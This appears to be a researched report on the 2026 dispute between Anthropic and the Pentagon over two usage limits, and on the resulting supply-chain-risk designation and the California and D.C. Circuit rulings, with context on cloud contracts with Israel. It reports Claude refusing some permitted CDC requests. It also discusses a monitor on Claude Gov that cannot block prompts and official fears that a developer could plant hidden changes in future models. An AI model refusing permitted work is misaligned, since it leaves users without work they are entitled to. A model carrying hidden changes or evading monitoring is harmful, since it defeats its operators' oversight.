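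In November 2026 a new Guardian investigation cited documents showing that the Israeli army had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians through facial recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026) adds that the army used Amazon's own recognition technology and had told the company about it. If so, Amazon cannot say in this case that it did not know how the army was using its service. But if the work falls under Nimbus and the leaked terms are accurate, Amazon could not suspend the service without breaking its contract. The photographs are separate from the phone calls, so the investigation does not confirm that the calls also went to Amazon.

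### Why Microsoft could leave more easily

The contract wording made the biggest difference. Microsoft's standard terms applied to the Israeli ministry and allowed the company to suspend a service, while Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that right to win the Nimbus contract. Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and leaked documents and people familiar with the negotiations suggest that it lost partly because the winners were willing to accept Israel's conditions. If Microsoft had won on those terms, it would probably have faced penalties for what it did in 2025. The Nimbus ban on suspending service is also stricter than the US rule against unilateral suspension, which leaves the supplier's usage limits in force and lets the supplier bring a claim.

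Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's accounts remotely because the recordings were on its own servers, mostly in the Netherlands. It could not have done that with software on the army's own machines, which it says it cannot monitor. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services. Nimbus reduces that risk by keeping the data in Israel. Google and Amazon run those data centres, so they could presumably still switch a service off, but they would be doing so on Israeli territory and in breach of an Israeli government contract.

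The unit also seems to have had a replacement in Amazon. That made Microsoft's withdrawal less disruptive for the army and less likely to protect the Palestinians whose calls the army had recorded. Israel would find it harder to replace Google and Amazon together, because Nimbus was meant to move much of the government onto their systems. But the move was slow, and thirty months after the award most ministries were still working with Microsoft, according to Globes' *Israeli ministries slow to adopt AWS, Google cloud services*.

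## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Unlike Microsoft, Anthropic could not switch off its product once the Pentagon was running it on classified networks, and Anthropic never tried to withdraw it. The dispute of early 2026 began when the Pentagon wanted to change terms that the Pentagon itself had already accepted, and Anthropic refused to give up two of them.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully. Lin relied on undisputed facts, many of them from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, so the account is more reliable on dates and documents than on motives. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering who led the talks for the Pentagon, has given a different version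 in interviews and in declarations to the court.

### The terms the Pentagon first accepted

Claude reached the military through other companies. Amazon had built secure computing systems for the intelligence agencies, and in 2023 and 2024 it invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. In 2024 Amazon and Anthropic joined Palantir to offer Claude on systems used by military and intelligence agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers. These models refuse fewer requests about subjects such as classified documents and military operations.

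In July 2025, Anthropic made its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office, worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic was to identify uses for Claude and eventually design a prototype, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The following month, Anthropic agreed to supply civilian agencies for a dollar each.

The Pentagon's suppliers had accepted a special version of Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 it had fewer restrictions than the commercial version and permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement.

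Michael thought the terms were still far too strict. He took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, and told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". He said these included using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. Anthropic has said the military used Claude for operational planning, so either that planning did not involve strikes or the terms differed between contracts. The company later agreed to drop most of its restrictions, so this complaint does not explain why the talks failed.

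### What Anthropic could see and control

Claude Gov has much weaker technical safeguards than the commercial version of Claude. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts.

Anthropic also cannot update a model after delivering it, as a software company would patch a program, and the model does not change through use. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone can use it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April the company told a federal appeals court it had no "kill switch".

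The two limits were therefore purely contractual. If the Pentagon broke one, Anthropic would probably find out only if someone told the company. The limits could still restrain officials who meant to honour their contracts, which is why the Pentagon wanted the limits removed.

The Pentagon, by contrast, claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Michael made this argument in a four-page memo written on 2 March, which became the government's whole justification for excluding the company. Government lawyers repeated the argument in their first reply to Anthropic's lawsuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. They later stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could reach a deployed model and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

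This second concern is more realistic, because developers do shape a model's behaviour before they deliver it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. But the Pentagon can test each new version and decline to install it. Those tests might miss a well-hidden change, but the same is true for any other developer's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its rivals'.

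### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic, the Pentagon then extended this demand to every current and future deployment of Claude, which put the company's existing military work at risk. In January Hegseth made similar wording standard for the department's AI contracts.

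Anthropic kept its two limits for different reasons. On autonomous weapons, its concern was reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but thought that today's AI was too unreliable to control them. Anthropic had never trained or tested Claude for the purpose. He said that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. This objection would weaken as the models improved.

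Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was about gaps in the law. Agencies may already buy commercial data about Americans, and AI can combine the scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, a problem that better models would make worse. Amodei argued that this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not prevent it.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or deploying autonomous weapons. Michael told Pirate Wires that watching Americans was not the department's business. He also asked why AI companies could buy databases and scrape the internet when he could not. The comparison is weak, because an AI company cannot arrest or prosecute the people whose data it collects.

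Michael was more open than Parnell on autonomous weapons. He described Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield whose weapons in space might have 90 seconds to tell a warhead from a decoy and destroy the warhead. He thought only machines could do this. The two officials may have had different systems in mind, but Michael's example shows that the Pentagon did want some weapons that could fire without a person deciding to.

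Most of the argument was about who would decide cases nobody had foreseen. Michael said he could not list every exception for a department of three million people. In emails the court released in June, he called Anthropic's proposed limits "just not workable" and told Amodei that the military did not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons (The Next Web, *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart*, 2026). So an exemption for missile defence was not enough for him. He wanted the law and the department's own rules to set the limits, and warned that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options (Lazarus, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war*, 2026).

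Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, strongly criticise the government's later actions but accept that its concern about reliability was real. If a supplier can restrict how the military uses a system during operations, the military may be unable to rely on that system. This is a good argument about weapons that must react within seconds, but a much weaker one about mass surveillance of Americans, where an agency would normally have time to discuss the use with its supplier or switch to another model.

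### Two disputed incidents

The two sides disagree about what Anthropic said at a meeting in December. Michael asked what would happen if hypersonic missiles were approaching and only an automated system could react in time. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's team thought this might be an exception, but said "just call me every time something happens". He said 20 people in the room could confirm it. In a court declaration, he dated the meeting to 4 December and wrote that the Pentagon would have had to phone for authorisation in real time.

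Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said that every version of the contract it proposed would have allowed Claude to support missile defence. Albergotti (2026) gives both versions in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in military decisions beyond the usage limits. Both accounts could be partly true, if someone suggested a phone call for unforeseen cases while the written drafts already covered missile defence. Even in Michael's version, the call would only have been a request for permission under the contract, and Claude would have kept working if nobody at Anthropic had answered.

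The other incident followed the American raid in January that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. The military used Palantir's software, which included Claude. Someone at Anthropic later asked Palantir about Claude's part in the raid. A senior Palantir executive, alarmed by what seemed to be disapproval, told the Pentagon. Michael called this the "trigger point" in the talks. He said Anthropic was seeking classified information and had implied it might withdraw its software if it disliked an operation. Anthropic denied expressing any concern and said its discussions with partners had been routine and technical.

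It is unclear from the court papers what the person at Anthropic meant. Lin noted that the question might have been about whether Claude could do the job, whether the operation was legal or moral, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and no one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection. Michael also weakened his own complaint by writing in his memo that the terms of service "clearly permitted" the use, which would have left Anthropic with no contractual reason to interfere.

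The incident explains why the Pentagon became more suspicious. A military that hears its supplier is asking about a secret raid may reasonably wonder what the supplier will do with the answer. But a developer that cannot see how customers use its model has few ways besides asking to check whether they follow its limits, and Anthropic's question to a partner helped bring on the crisis.

### The ultimatum

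By February the argument was public. Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed both in a New York Times interview on 12 February. Hegseth had said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". An unnamed Pentagon source told reporters that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price". Michael thought Anthropic was leaking details of the talks to attract OpenAI's researchers and customers who disliked Trump. The private emails were more polite, and the two men kept exchanging drafts.

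On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest the model was unsafe or insecure, but he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until the afternoon of Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

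Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused the terms, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Another official told reporters that Hegseth would do both.

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory". The Pentagon could have answered that a product may be indispensable even if its maker is unreliable, which would be a reason to compel supply while looking for a replacement. But it is much harder to see why the government would force a company to keep providing a model that officials thought the company might sabotage.

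Anthropic refused the Pentagon's new terms but was willing to keep performing its contract on the old ones, or on looser ones that kept the two limits. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the solution was to cancel the contract. Endrias and Rozenshtein likewise thought the Pentagon could simply have declined to renew it and moved to a competitor.

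Replacing Claude would have taken time. Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the all-lawful-purposes policy for unclassified work, but officials said that only xAI had also signed for classified systems, where Claude was already established. Michael had a possible conflict of interest, as The Next Web relays reports that his financial disclosures showed he held xAI stock. This does not prove that the stock affected his judgement, and Hegseth and Trump took the same position.

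Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had told Michael that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". But the company was not withdrawing from the negotiations, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

At 3.47 pm on Friday, before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social, his social network, that the government would stop using Anthropic's technology and would never do business with the company again. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and he forbade every company that did business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon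 and Google, which provided the computing power it needed to operate.

### The terms of the exit

The government issued four sets of instructions within a week, and they did not match.

| Date | Instruction | Who had to act | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump's post | Every federal agency had to stop using Anthropic's technology | Immediately, but with six months for the Pentagon and similar users |
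| 27 February | Hegseth's post | Military contractors, suppliers and partners had to stop dealing with Anthropic | Immediately, though the Pentagon would keep Claude for up to six months |
| 3 March | Hegseth's formal letter | Anthropic could no longer supply the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Immediately, with 30 days for Anthropic to appeal |
| 5 March | Memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer | The department had to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks | Within 180 days, so by 1 September |

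Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In his statement of 26 February, he promised to avoid disrupting military operations during the transition and said that Claude would remain available "for as long as required" on the terms Anthropic had proposed, which included the two limits.

Trump and Hegseth replaced this offer with an order. Hegseth said that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. Trump said that if the company was not helpful during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences". Neither man cited a law or contract term that required Anthropic to continue, or said whether the two limits would apply during the phase-out.

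Anthropic faced exclusion from future work and threats of punishment if it left too soon, rather than an ordinary termination for convenience. The order probably made little difference to the models already on classified networks, since Anthropic could not have shut them down. The Pentagon may still have needed technical support and continued permission to use the software. Trump threatened to punish Anthropic if it refused to help, but the company had not refused and had promised to keep serving the Pentagon.

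The military kept using Claude after Trump announced the ban. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that American strikes on Iran used Anthropic's technology hours after the announcement. Several civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems within a week. The Pentagon gave itself the longest time to stop using Claude, although it had the most to fear from sabotage. It had practical reasons for the delay, since Claude was already part of its operations, but the delay is hard to reconcile with Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable the model during a battle.

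The negotiations continued after the formal decision. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei what appears to have been updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received Hegseth's letter at 8.48 that evening.

The same day, The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to staff on 27 February. In it, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused both OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. The leak may have damaged the talks, but it cannot have been a reason for the designation, which was already complete.

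Amodei then wrote publicly that the two sides had been having "productive conversations" about keeping Claude in service with the two limits in place, or about a smooth transition if they could not agree. Michael replied on X that there was no active negotiation, as Fortune (2026) reported on 6 March. Anthropic sued on 9 March. The district court later concluded that the government had been negotiating by email while punishing the company in public, and that it would plausibly have made a quiet deal once the punishment was over.

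## The courts on punishing a supplier that refuses

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts on 9 March 2026. It won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. It lost in Washington on 25 September, when two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The outcomes differed partly because the courts were applying different laws, but the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted and whether it should have warned Anthropic first.

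### Two laws and two definitions

Hegseth relied on two statutes when he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that these were separate designations under separate legal authorities, which it had to challenge in different places.

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it worried that the Pentagon's dependence on global technology suppliers left its networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Any agency head can use it, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear a challenge.

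| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
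| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

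The 2018 law uses "any person" instead of "adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert", and these differences mattered most. An American company that has negotiated openly for months is hard to call an adversary, but it is certainly a person. Subverting a system means undermining it, whereas a pilot can manipulate an aircraft's controls without doing anything wrong. The Pentagon therefore had a better chance under the 2018 law from the start.

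### The California ruling

Lin decided that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment, a company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

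Government lawyers argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation are not protected. Lin disagreed because Amodei had also been arguing publicly about the proper limits on military AI. She inferred the motive from the officials' words. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had increased as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

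The government also said it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. She also pointed to a court filing in which the government said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. She reasoned that, if this was the fear, signing the contract would not have protected the company. This second point is weaker, because the Pentagon might have been more willing to trust a supplier that had signed.

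Lin then held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The Fifth Amendment requires this when the government damages a company's reputation and takes away a legal right, in this case the right to be considered for government work. Officials can act first in an emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. Lin saw no emergency, because the Pentagon itself decides when to install a new version of Claude. Notice would have let Anthropic correct Michael's mistaken belief that it could disable Claude during an operation.

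Lin held that Congress's concern in the 2010 law was covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or "stubbornly" insisting on its terms. She called the government's reading "breathtakingly broad" because it would let the secretary exclude any company he found too difficult to trust.

The Pentagon also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth had to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. Michael's memo was dated the first working day after Hegseth announced the decision on X, which Lin took as a sign that officials had written the reasons to fit it.

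Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Its lawyers asked Lin to treat the post announcing the ban as having no legal effect, but nobody had withdrawn it. She noted that the Pentagon could still enforce the ban by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it. The 2010 law lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, but not control what other agencies buy or what contractors do in their unrelated business.

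Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using Claude, and she ruled for some agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. But she granted a permanent injunction and refused to delay it for seven days, pointing out that the government had been complying with her temporary order since 26 March without reporting any harm.

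The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the Pentagon free to refuse the two limits, end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from a competitor. The government generally has more freedom to react to a contractor's speech when managing its own contracts than when regulating the public. But Judge Lin thought that a ban across the whole government and an order to private companies went far beyond managing contracts.

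The Constitution places some limits on even ordinary contract decisions. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin wrote that the law had already settled the question against the government.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The majority in Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without any bad motive. A commentary by the technology trade association CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Katsas, who wrote the opinion, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the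 definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic's training of Claude met this definition. The company trains its models to refuse some tasks, and the D.C. Circuit found that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the 2025 example at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the commercial model. On the majority's reading, a developer that builds in a refusal meets the definition even if it announces the refusal in advance, because it is controlling how the product works and denying the user a function.

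Anthropic repeated that it had no "kill switch". Katsas thought this missed the point, because the company shapes each new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon could keep an old model it had tested, but that model would soon fall behind rival models.

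The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would work. Allowing some uses of Claude and forbidding others would have meant examining what each contractor did with it, and Katsas wrote that Hegseth was entitled to prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense.

The Pentagon gave Anthropic no advance notice, relying on the exception for urgent cases. The majority held that any mistake in doing so had done no harm. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his decision. Since Anthropic had now made its arguments and failed, the majority reasoned, it could not show that an earlier chance would have helped. This reasoning gives a supplier little protection, because an official can make up for the lack of notice by rejecting the objections later. The majority also dismissed the constitutional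 claim, holding that the need to move quickly justified hearing from Anthropic afterwards.

The free speech claim failed because the majority found that Anthropic's advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects the company's statements about AI safety, but he concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company because of its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

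### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson's dissent focused on the meaning of the 2018 law and did not try to settle the constitutional claims. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She therefore read "otherwise manipulate" as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The law's legislative history persuaded her that Congress had been concerned about "nefarious actors". In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

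She also objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit on its product would count as a risk as soon as the Pentagon found the limit unreasonable. Whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Clearinghouse's online case summary, misreports Henderson's dissent. It states that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition, when she concluded that it did not.

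The statute's wording partly supports both sides. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the other items do not require malice. It also replaced "adversary" with "any person" in 2018, and judges usually assume that such a change has a purpose. But "any person" identifies who can create a risk without settling what that person has to do. Henderson's strongest point is that every developer of large language models trains them to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading every one of them manipulates its product. The definition then covers almost everyone, and the secretary is free to choose which supplier to exclude.

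### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts do not disagree about the definitions. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the 2010 law, which it considered narrower. A company that is not an adversary who might subvert a system, as the 2010 law requires, can still meet the other law's definition, which covers a person who might manipulate one.

The two courts disagree about motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, largely on the basis of the same memo. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the decision, while Katsas found no causal link. Some of this difference comes from what each court was reviewing. The appeal judges were reviewing the narrower exclusion, while Lin was also reviewing posts by Trump and Hegseth that included talk of "Leftwing nut jobs" and arrogance. The courts also considered different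 speech. Katsas wrote about Anthropic's support for regulating AI, and Lin counted its public explanation of why it had refused the contract.

The timing gives Katsas some support. Two days before Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth threatened the designation as the penalty for refusing them. But the dispute was already in the press by then, and Michael counted the publicity against the company in his memo. The refusal and the publicity probably both contributed. When motives are mixed, the result depends heavily on whether the government has to prove that it would have acted anyway, and Lin required it to prove that.

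The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own 18 August decision about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Lin described that decision as requiring the Pentagon to have a specific reason for acting before it notified Hesai, not just a general appeal to national security. A month later, Katsas and Rao accepted that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly against Anthropic, although the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Claude. The Pentagon could answer that stopping new work from depending on Claude was urgent, even if removing the existing software took longer.

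Accounts also differ on the military operation abroad that alarmed the Pentagon. Katsas described a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which accepted that the contract permitted the use. The incident is better evidence that officials had become nervous about Anthropic, and their nervousness was enough for judges who thought they owed the Pentagon "more deference" on national security.

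### The arguments from outside

Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including the American Civil Liberties Union, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the Defense Production Act was fairly favourable to the government in places, also filed a brief for the company. The only brief supporting the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump. The filings show that the designation worried a wide range of people outside government, but they did not persuade the majority.

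In a statement from AFPI on the California ruling, Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying from such a supplier, but it does not explain why the Pentagon needed a law against sabotage when it could have ended the contract.

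The government's best answer is that ending Anthropic's own agreement would not have removed Claude from Palantir's software, since Claude reached the military mainly through other companies' products. An exclusion under the 2018 law also covers subcontracts for work the agency has ordered. Lin rejected a version of this argument under the 2010 law, partly because Michael's memo did not mention the problem and partly because ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontracts with excluded firms. But those rules apply after an agency has suspended or debarred a company (formally barred it from federal contracts) or begun to debar it, and they make an exception for off-the-shelf products. The Pentagon could have asked each prime contractor to replace Claude, though this would have been slower.

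CCIA, which had joined a brief for Anthropic, argues that the D.C. Circuit has turned a defence against malicious foreign spying into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". CCIA's members sell technology to the government and have an interest in limiting this power, but the objection is sound. The Pentagon can now threaten to exclude a supplier during negotiations, and the supplier cannot defeat the threat by proving its good faith. In the California case, trade associations reported that the government's actions had already led to "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". They feared that their members could be treated the same way without any findings or process.

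Criticism also came from the right. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the American Enterprise Institute before the D.C. Circuit ruled, Calvert (2026) welcomed Lin's decision and argued that it showed the problems that arise when officials make flimsy claims that a business is a security threat and attack it on social media.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

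Anthropic told Lin that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon by 50 to 100%. It put its total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a health regulator with no part in the military dispute.

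These are the company's own estimates, and they assume that every measure stayed in force. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because, since March, her order had blocked the measures she was reviewing. But that order did not cover the exclusion under the 2018 law, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that exclusion during the case. Anthropic's revenue therefore grew while the exclusion was in effect, which suggests that the broader bans threatened its business much more.

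In April, the appeal judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, and sided with the Pentagon.

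An exclusion can also cause a supplier to lose business that the law does not restrict. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors could consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Contractors are allowed to use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but some will find it simpler to drop the product than to prove that this work is separate from their Pentagon work.

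Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was making available for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Lin cited news reports from about the same time that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun to deploy the model. A phase-out period would explain why the department kept using an old model, but not why one of its agencies would adopt a new one from a company the secretary had called a security risk. Lin said the government had offered no evidence to explain the contradiction.

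### Rehearing and appeals

After the September ruling, the measures against Anthropic stood as follows.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Claude | Every federal agency | Lin barred most of the agencies in the case from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic | All military contractors, in all their business | Lin held it unlawful |
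| Designation under the 2010 law | The Pentagon's national security systems | Lin held it unlawful |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | The Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Anthropic had defeated three of the four measures, but the fourth still kept it out of the Pentagon. Lin's ruling could not overturn that exclusion, because the 2018 law bars other courts from reviewing exclusions made under it.

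On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, before the full court rather than a three-judge panel. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's own words point to different threats. The full court might also take the case because of the disagreement with the August decision about notice.

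In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit is likely to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and courts grant few petitions for rehearing. When he wrote on 20 November, the full court had not yet agreed to hear the case. If it declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

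On 2 April, the government appealed against Lin's temporary order in the California case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any challenge to Lin's August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. Bot Mutiny cites a Wired report that appeals over both rulings could last for years. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude still applied to its own contracts, and the company had no prospect of a final ruling soon.

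### What a supplier can safely refuse

A developer can safely decline to sell to the Pentagon in the first place, although the Defense Production Act is a separate risk. Neither court suggested that a company has to bid for military work, and even Thayer accepts that it may turn the work down. A developer can also criticise military policy, since both courts treated public argument about AI safety as protected speech. But if it refused a contract term around the same time, it may struggle to prove that its criticism caused a later penalty.

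Refusing a term is much riskier once the military is using the model. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon may treat the refusal as evidence of a supply chain risk if the Pentagon considers the term essential and the developer controls how the model is trained, as almost every developer does. Keeping the limit in the contract but removing the matching refusals from the model would probably not help. Anthropic had already supplied the Pentagon with models that refused less, and the majority was concerned about what it might put in the next version.

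The potential penalty is smaller than the one Hegseth announced in February. An exclusion under the 2018 law covers only the agency that imposes it and contractors' work for that agency. Other agencies can keep buying the model, and contractors can keep using it for other work. A large developer with many commercial customers may be able to bear that loss, but a small company that sells mainly to the armed forces may not survive it.

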